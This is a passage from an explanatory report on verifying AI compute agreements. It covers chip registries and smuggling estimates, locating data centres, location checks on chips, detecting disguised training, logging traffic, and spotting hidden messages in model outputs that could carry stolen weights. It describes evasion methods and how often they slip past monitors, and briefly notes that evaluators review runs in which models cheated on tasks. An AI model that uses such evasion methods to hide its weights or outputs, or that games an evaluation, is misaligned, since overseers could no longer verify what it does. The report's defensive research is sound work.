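A new registry would lack entries for the millions of chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest establishing a starting count through declarations and physical inspections, or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping the counted chips under observation. An American registry would also miss chips that China makes for itself, though these are a small part of the total so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

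### How many chips there are, and who has them

Without a registry, the best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses each chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch's researchers estimated sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports. The figure counts delivered chips, which may take time to come online, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes.

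In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the January figure would reach nearly 40 million by the end of 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* had estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so growth seems to have slowed. Even at the slower rate, a year-old count misses more than half of the chips.

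Epoch calculates from customs records and estimates of domestic production that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad. An American company's chips in Malaysia therefore count as American in the database of ownership and Malaysian in the database of location.

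The error ranges are fairly narrow for large public companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's own chips amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Estimates for China are weaker. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that even legal sales before the first American restrictions in October 2022 are hard to estimate, because Nvidia sold the same chips worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. Epoch's estimates of chip ownership also leave out smuggled chips, according to its *AI chip owners*.

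### Estimating the smuggled share

Even Nvidia accepts that its chips are being smuggled, but the number is disputed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

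The researchers calculated the figure in two ways, one of which starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Most of these are from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The researchers reduced these figures to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This produced a median of 530,000.

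The other calculation starts with the Chinese market, where selling the restricted chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the estimated number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range up to 2.3 million.

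Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. The true total is a quarter more than the known cases if they detect 80%, and ten times the known cases if they detect 10%. Epoch's median of 25% draws partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct evidence for chips. Feldgoise similarly told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum and that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

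Other estimates are similar. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch's model of the Chinese market follows the CNAS method, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. If reporters have overlooked a major route, all three estimates will be too low.

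### Finding data centres from outside

Chip records show what a country has bought. To find out where it has put the chips, analysts look for data centres. Satellite images show most of what a large site needs, including its substation, backup generators and cooling equipment. Pictures from different months also show when construction started and how fast it is going.

The cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling system has to remove about as many megawatts as the chips draw. An analyst can estimate the chips' power draw by identifying the type of cooling unit, counting the units and multiplying by their typical capacity. The estimate is approximate, because operators install spares and a unit's capacity depends on how hard it runs. A half-empty building may also have all its cooling in place before the chips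 arrive.

Documents can narrow the estimate. Grid operators record connection requests, and local authorities issue permits for buildings, generators and water use. These records usually state the maximum a site may use, which gives an upper limit on its size. Public bodies also publish tenders when they buy equipment. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data, and identified university purchases as one of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

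As of September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre by power capacity, with an estimated 946 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. A Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI.

Sites as large as these attract attention, but public sources miss most of the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset of known systems covered only 10–20% of global capacity in March 2025. Governments presumably find more, because they have better satellites and secret sources, but they do not publish how much.

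It is also hard to tell whether a large building is an AI data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists electricity use and infrared images of waste heat among the ways to detect large clusters of chips. But climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for AI training. Until somebody measures that, officials can't say how far to trust a power reading.

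### From power to compute

Once analysts know a site's power, they can estimate how much training it could do. Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW, and each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server, the network and the cooling:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 71,000 chips

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, these chips together perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about four days.

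Power per chip is the least certain input, because newer chips do more work per watt. Two published totals provide a check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the global stock of 15 million needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kW each.

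| Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 100 MW | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 kW (worked example) | 71,000 | 40 days |
| 1.1 kW (OpenAI's total) | 89,000 | 32 days |
| 0.7 kW (world total) | 150,000 | 19 days |

The totals may count cooling differently, which could explain part of the gap. Still, an analyst who knows a site's power but not its chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Older, less efficient chips would shift the estimate in the other direction, because they provide less compute for the same 100 MW. The calculation also gives only what the site *could* do, since its chips may be serving users or idle.

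### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Officials could also check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a private key (a secret code stored in its hardware) and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay shows the maximum distance it could be from the server.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of a round trip means at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply eight milliseconds later, the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Replies to servers in several cities narrow the area further. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the signal may have taken an indirect route or been delayed by congestion.

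*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concluded that a software version of this check seemed feasible and fairly cheap. It is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and knowing the country is often enough to enforce an export rule. The paper recommended combining it with a central registry, so that officials could compare a chip's declared location with the measured one.

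The check depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A chip that stops replying gives officials a reason to investigate, but it may be broken or switched off. The location also doesn't identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or working for an intermediary with ties to China.

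CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met their standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling conditions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in these simulations. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results in person.

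An inspection also shows only what was there on the day. Epoch's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. To follow shipments, American officials have secretly placed tracking devices in selected consignments that they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

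The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require them. A House committee approved the bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A revised version from June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a government assessment of the possible methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's options as inspections, statements by companies and signal-delay checks. These differ greatly in strength, since a company's statement adds little if the company itself is under suspicion.

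The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the House included the bill in its final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export measures. Congress expected to vote within days, but the Act was not yet law.

Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether they could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia already has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. Data-centre operators choose whether to install it, so it may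 help honest operators track their chips but will not expose any that are hiding them.

### Customers who rent chips

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has the best record of what the developer used. Ansari notes that cloud companies already collect data on chip types, chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. In the worked example, each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a provider could report a customer who passed a quarter of it, or about 17 million chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data.

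Usage reports are of little use unless the provider knows who the customer is. Banks have to verify their customers' identities and find out who ultimately owns the companies they serve, and several proposals would give cloud providers similar duties. Each provider could do this fairly easily, but none can see what a customer rents elsewhere. Somebody would have to add up the reports from all providers, including those in other countries.

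The United States came close to requiring such checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks still had a legal basis in a January 2021 order, but the department does not appear to have completed the rule.

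Chinese companies can generally rent American chips located abroad legally, though some users and purposes are restricted. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay from May 2026, estimated how much they rent by subtracting what American AI companies use from the capacity of the large American providers. The result was between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because providers don't publish the figure and, to the author's knowledge, don't give it to the US government.

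Even the low end slightly exceeds Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. A government that wants to know what Chinese developers can train would therefore learn at least as much from cloud companies' rental records as from catching smugglers. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to these rentals, but it is not one of the three export measures in the defence bill.

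### How large a hidden site could be

A developer willing to wait a year could perform 10²⁶ FLOP with about 8,000 H100s, which would draw 11 MW. That is just over 1% of Colossus 2's power, and many ordinary data centres and factories use as much. The American order of 2023 required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, so a cluster of 8,000 would have been far below the threshold.

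Such a site could probably stay undetected for a long time if analysts had only satellite images and electricity data. The building and power supply of a 100 MW site would be hard to miss, but analysts might still need purchase records or an informant to establish that it contained AI chips. A secret gigawatt site is much less plausible, because building it, connecting it to a power source and filling it with several hundred thousand chips would each leave evidence.

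How closely a hidden site could match leading models depends on how fast those models advance. Few models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2025, so a year of training on 11 MW could roughly match the training compute of a leading model from that time. A run ten times larger, finished in 100 days, would need about 290,000 H100s and 400 MW. A small secret project would therefore fall behind in compute but could still produce a dangerous model, especially if better algorithms made up part of the difference.

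Splitting a run among several sites makes detection even harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so an international agreement might have to cover even fairly small data centres. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. A chip missing from the supply chain is a warning even if nobody knows where it went.

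Their approach works best for chips that officials have tracked since manufacture. It would do less about chips already smuggled, since 8,000 H100s is just over 1% of Epoch's median estimate of what had reached China by the end of 2025.

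## Checking what the chips are being used for

An inspector who has found a data centre and counted its chips still doesn't know what the chips are being used for. The same chips can train a new model one month and run an old one for customers the next. The operator could prove how it uses them by giving inspectors access to its systems, but those hold the model's parameters, the developer's methods and the customers' data, which no state will show to a rival. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to verify a workload, meaning the kind of work the chips are doing, without exposing its contents.

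Suppose two states agree to limit large training runs, and one declares that a certain data centre runs only inference. The site draws 100 MW and holds 71,000 H100s, as in the earlier power calculation, so it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about 40 days. An inspector from the other state has to judge whether the declaration is true.

### Signals from the chips

AI chips already measure their own activity. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access, data transfers and power. An inspector can feed these readings to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell training from inference. The readings contain no parameters, questions or answers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy with this method across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% for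 the best-disguised training tested.

The main weakness is forgery rather than disguise. Software under the operator's control reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could fake them, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The inspector owns the probe, and the operator can't change its readings without changing what the chip does. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, based on 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open-weight models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Training stands out mainly because each step ends by updating the model's parameters, which inference never does.

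They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A classifier not trained on the disguise being tested detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule aimed at the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so an operator using them would need more time or more chips.

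Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording the current during permitted work and flagging anything that differed. This suits the example because the state has declared exactly what the site does, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the method depends on complete and accurate reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly, which alerts the inspector to the problem. If the operator corrupts them, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that it has failed.

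One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip. At the same rate, 71,000 chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to watch a sample of chips or respond only when many chips triggered alarms at once.

A single meter on the site's main power supply would be much easier to install. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises tested often evaded detection, and the method still caught at least 87% of those runs when it observed them for a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise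 required 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well.

These power figures come from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the alarm. If the method works as well in a real building and the alarm does not go off, the inspector could largely rule out an ordinary training run that occupied most of the site, but would still not know which model was running there.

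### A sealed record of the traffic

A data centre that serves users has to receive questions and send answers, and an inspector can record this traffic without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on every cable between the site and the outside world calculate a hash of each message. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can realistically reconstruct the data from it. The inspector receives only the hashes and the time of each message, while the operator keeps the original messages.

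Weeks or months later, the inspector picks some of the hashes. The operator must send the original messages for those hashes to a secure facility, where computers confirm that they match the hashes and check them against the operator's declaration. The inspector learns the result but doesn't see the messages.

A modest sample is enough. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

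1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An inspector who checks 3,200 records has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one in a thousand, however much traffic the site handles.

The operator also needs protection, because a device an inspector installs could be a spying tool. The design splits the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator gets its own copy of the signal and can confirm that nothing but hashes is leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

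At the example site, this record wouldn't stop the state from training a model in secret, but it would make the model hard to remove. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the operator would have to account for that much outgoing data or hide it inside ordinary answers. The method fails if data can leave the building another way, such as through an unrecorded cable or on a disk in somebody's bag, so it also depends on physical security. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

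### Slower connections between chips

Inspectors can also make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to detect it. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to keep combining their calculations of how to change the parameters. Chips that serve users mostly send and receive text, which is far less data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else.

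Suppose one such group produces 50,000 tokens a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the formatting around each token takes up about 200 bytes, so the group needs an outgoing connection of roughly 10 megabytes a second. Sending a full set of updates for the 4 × 10¹¹-parameter model, about 800 gigabytes, would take 22 hours over that connection. Ordinary training needs an exchange of this kind about once a second.

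The inspector checks the wiring and network equipment and needs no access to code, parameters or customer data. If the limits hold, the inspector can be fairly confident that the site's 71,000 chips are not working together on one conventional training run. A single group of chips could still perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is far below the legal thresholds but enough for a great deal of fine-tuning.

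Progress in training methods could weaken this approach. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody has shown that these methods work at that scale. There is also no published analysis of how slow a connection must be to prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing, so negotiators would have little basis for choosing a limit.

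### Re-running a sample of the work

The traffic record shows that the site sent certain answers, but not that the declared model produced them. To check, an inspector can run the declared model on the same questions on a separate, trusted server and compare the answers. They won't always match exactly, because a language model picks each token partly at random and small rounding differences between machines can change the choice.

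*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with this by fixing the random numbers and calculating how likely each token was given those numbers. Genuine answers nearly always fit, while an operator that altered tokens to carry a hidden message would produce unlikely ones. In tests on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity usable for smuggling and raised false alarms on about one token in ten thousand. Getting a one-terabyte model out through its answers would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, according to the paper.

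Re-running also works for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model's layers into blocks and records hashes of the intermediate results passing between them. A customer can later choose blocks and training steps, and the system recomputes only those, inside a protected area of a processor. Ansari describes similar proposals for very large runs, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and an inspector repeats the training between two of them. These methods would be relevant if the state in the example also declared some small, permitted training.

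A state won't send its best model to a rival's computers to be checked, and the rival won't trust results from the state's own computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest running all of these checks in a data centre that both sides have secured and both trust, which they call "a tall order". The data would stay inside the centre, and only the results of the checks would leave it.

If the samples match, the inspector can be confident that the declared inference took place. But the site could have run all of it and still trained a model in the hours left over.

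### Accounting for every chip-hour

To close this gap, the inspector adds up the chip-hours available and subtracts those whose use the state has demonstrated. In a year, 71,000 chips provide about 622 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million of these at 40% utilisation, or 11% of the total. The state therefore has to account for at least 89% of its chip-hours, including idle time, before the inspector can rule out such a run in the remainder. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it has to account for about 99%.

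The operator supplies a log of jobs, listing the chips each one used and how long it took. Re-running a sample shows whether the jobs were real and how long they should have taken. Otherwise, an operator could claim that light work had kept the chips fully busy. Power readings can confirm that chips logged as idle were not in use. The inspector doesn't need to see the log if the trusted data centre does the calculations.

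Power readings are a poor substitute for the rest of the evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, on Nvidia's A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's entire declared capacity. Re-running the declared work under further restrictions cut this to about 6%. At the example site, 6% of a year's peak capacity is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the inspector would need another kind of evidence to rule out a run just above 10²⁶.

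### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running and accounting
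- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The taps and sensors are of little use unless somebody makes sure the operator can't bypass them, so physical inspections are needed even though they are not a separate layer. Inspectors are also among the most common features of proposed international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven of them, but re-running of declared work in only three.

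Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Having several layers helps because each will sometimes fail. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only about 3% of the time. If all three relied on the same chip software, anyone who corrupted that software would defeat them all, and the combined miss rate would still be 30%.

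To train a large model at the example site, the state would have to falsify the chips' logs, smooth out the power signal, invent a year of plausible jobs and keep its engineers quiet. Keeping the engineers quiet may be the hardest, because concealment on this scale would probably involve many people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family.

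The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A small, loyal team might never produce a whistleblower, and trained staff can lie in interviews. An intelligence agency can act without the other state's consent, but other governments may be unable to check its claims.

The layers are less independent in practice than in the calculation. For example, taps and power meters both depend on control of the building. A War on the Rocks essay argues more generally that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. Better analysis of a site's data detects more violations, but it also reveals more about activities that the agreement doesn't cover. A government's domestic opponents can also use the remaining uncertainty to demand more checks.

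### What is ready now

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale. Some appear twice in the table because a basic version is more mature than a stronger one.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; classifying workloads when the operator cooperates; rough power monitoring; trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; chip export controls; licensing based on reports; controls on chipmaking equipment |
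| Near-term | Classifying workloads when the operator is evasive; power monitoring specific to AI; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries | Remote checks using existing commercial security features | Limits on outside network equipment; full controls on chip production |
| Requires R&D | Operation counters built into chips for inspectors; location checks built into hardware | Protected chip areas that prove what ran; proof of training; tamper-proof monitoring processors; remote checks that withstand a state | Off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences that the chip itself enforces |
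| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Connection limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Most methods that are ready for governments to use reveal where chips are or who is using them, and were designed for operators that broadly cooperate. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, because making hardware that nobody can tamper with is unrealistic.

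Several studies published since Ansari's review in April have tested methods on real hardware, but on a very small scale. Gargiulo and Kulp's study and Kimpson's both used one H200 chip hosted by the British engineering firm Amodo, and the models in Kimpson's recordings had only 168 million parameters. Nobody has published a test of the whole set of methods in a large working data centre.

Larger pilots are under way. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes Amodo's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, and a testbed of H100 servers run by the start-up Lucid Computing. At Lucid's testbed, a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. These results could be more informative than another high accuracy figure, because researchers who test their own systems can only try the disguises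 they think of.

If the state in the example invited inspectors today, they could walk through the building, count the chips, install power meters, interview staff and compare the electricity bills with the declared work. They would probably catch a careless violation but not a careful one. Where the evidence is insufficient, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require the chips to be off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm this. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying that they are running inference, but the state loses the use of its data centre.

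### Why limits on research are harder to check

A limit on training runs leaves developers free to improve their algorithms, so some proposed agreements would also restrict research. Scher examined how governments could verify such a restriction and concluded that secret data centres are the hardest part, because experiments need few chips.

One analysis that Scher cites examined the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

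Permitted and forbidden research can also look the same from outside. A power meter may distinguish training from inference, but it can't show whether an experiment tests a new training algorithm or a safety technique. An operator could also truthfully declare that the 71,000 chips were running inference and still be doing AI research, if they were running thousands of copies of a model that designed experiments and wrote research code. To detect this, inspectors would need automated checks on what users ask and what the model answers, which is the information operators most want to protect.

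Two things make it easier at present to check what chips are being used for. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to notice. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to reach. This second advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project would then still need chips but hardly any experts.

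Scher lists 28 mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. For organisations that declare themselves, Scher favours automated review of code and of the text that models process. Inspectors could also check large training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. They might never find a small laboratory that developed a forbidden technique, but they could stop its owners from using the technique on the largest clusters.

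### The July 2026 request and the time needed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nolan (2026) reported the number of signatures the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the total later passed 1,300.

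The statement says that companies may be close to automating AI research, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. Verification would provide part of those means, since each side would want proof that the others had slowed down too. The statement doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

The American think tank IFP examined the request later in 2026 and found a stronger case for preparing to slow down than for slowing down now. It warned that without better verification, "pacing" might mean pausing, because governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It judged that none of the main verification technologies was mature and said that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

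IFP proposed a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders, led jointly by industry and the US government's AI institute. The consortium would set up shared test hardware, build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and run a contest in which teams would try to cheat on mock agreements without other teams catching them. A single rack of current chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions, more than most university laboratories can afford.

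Estimates of how long this would take depend on whether the equipment goes inside new chips or around existing ones. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the replacement would be finished between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

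Equipment that fits around existing chips could arrive sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to chips already in use. They expected most other methods to need years of research. When Ansari reviewed the field 17 months later, the broader design was still at an early stage. Harack and colleagues thought a few years of serious effort would be enough for data centres, assuming that states installed purpose-built verification hardware and also built a data centre that both sides could verify.

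IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who predict that AI research will be fully automated in 2028. If they are even roughly right, few of the chips in use when governments most want an agreement will have been designed for verification, so inspectors will have to rely on retrofitted equipment, site visits and human sources.

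## Measuring what models can do

To find out whether a finished model can break into a power company's network, somebody has to set it tasks and score its work. A government could not learn this from even a complete account of the developer's chips. Small decisions about the tasks and the scoring can change the score a great deal, so officials who rely on it need to know how the evaluators arrived at it.

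### One evaluation from start to finish

*Best Practice*, guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, tells evaluators to define the purpose of a test and exactly what it measures before they run anything. For example, an institute may want to know whether a new model would help criminals break into company networks. "Hacking" is too vague to measure, so the institute might instead measure how often the model, starting from one stolen staff password, can take control of a company's main server without human help. It would also record what this leaves out, such as tricking employees into giving their passwords away.

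Engineers then build copies of small company networks in a sandbox, which keeps the model from affecting anything outside it. They vary the difficulty, because a test that every model passes or every model fails doesn't show how models differ. They hide a string of characters on each main server, where only a successful intruder could read it, so that a program can check whether the model broke in.

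In the next step, elicitation, the evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. They try out prompts, tools and settings on a few practice tasks, because a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model perform poorly. They also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards switched on, because a model may refuse to attack a network even if it is able to.

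METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit evaluates AI models. Its staff do their tuning on a small set of tasks, then run each task in a larger, separate set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. This could in theory take a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and reviewers have to look for runs in which the model cheated.

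The institute also needs to compare models with humans. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. In 2024, the American and British institutes tested how well OpenAI's o1 could improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved, o1 averaged 48%, according to NIST. For the criminal threat, the institute would ideally also compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Such "uplift" studies are the most direct way to measure how much a model would help criminals, but they need many participants.

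### Why 87 may be no better than 83

The last step is to state the uncertainty. Canada's AI safety institute explains how in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. In its example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The questions are a sample of the similar ones the evaluators could have asked, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different sample. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this, runs from 74% to 89%.

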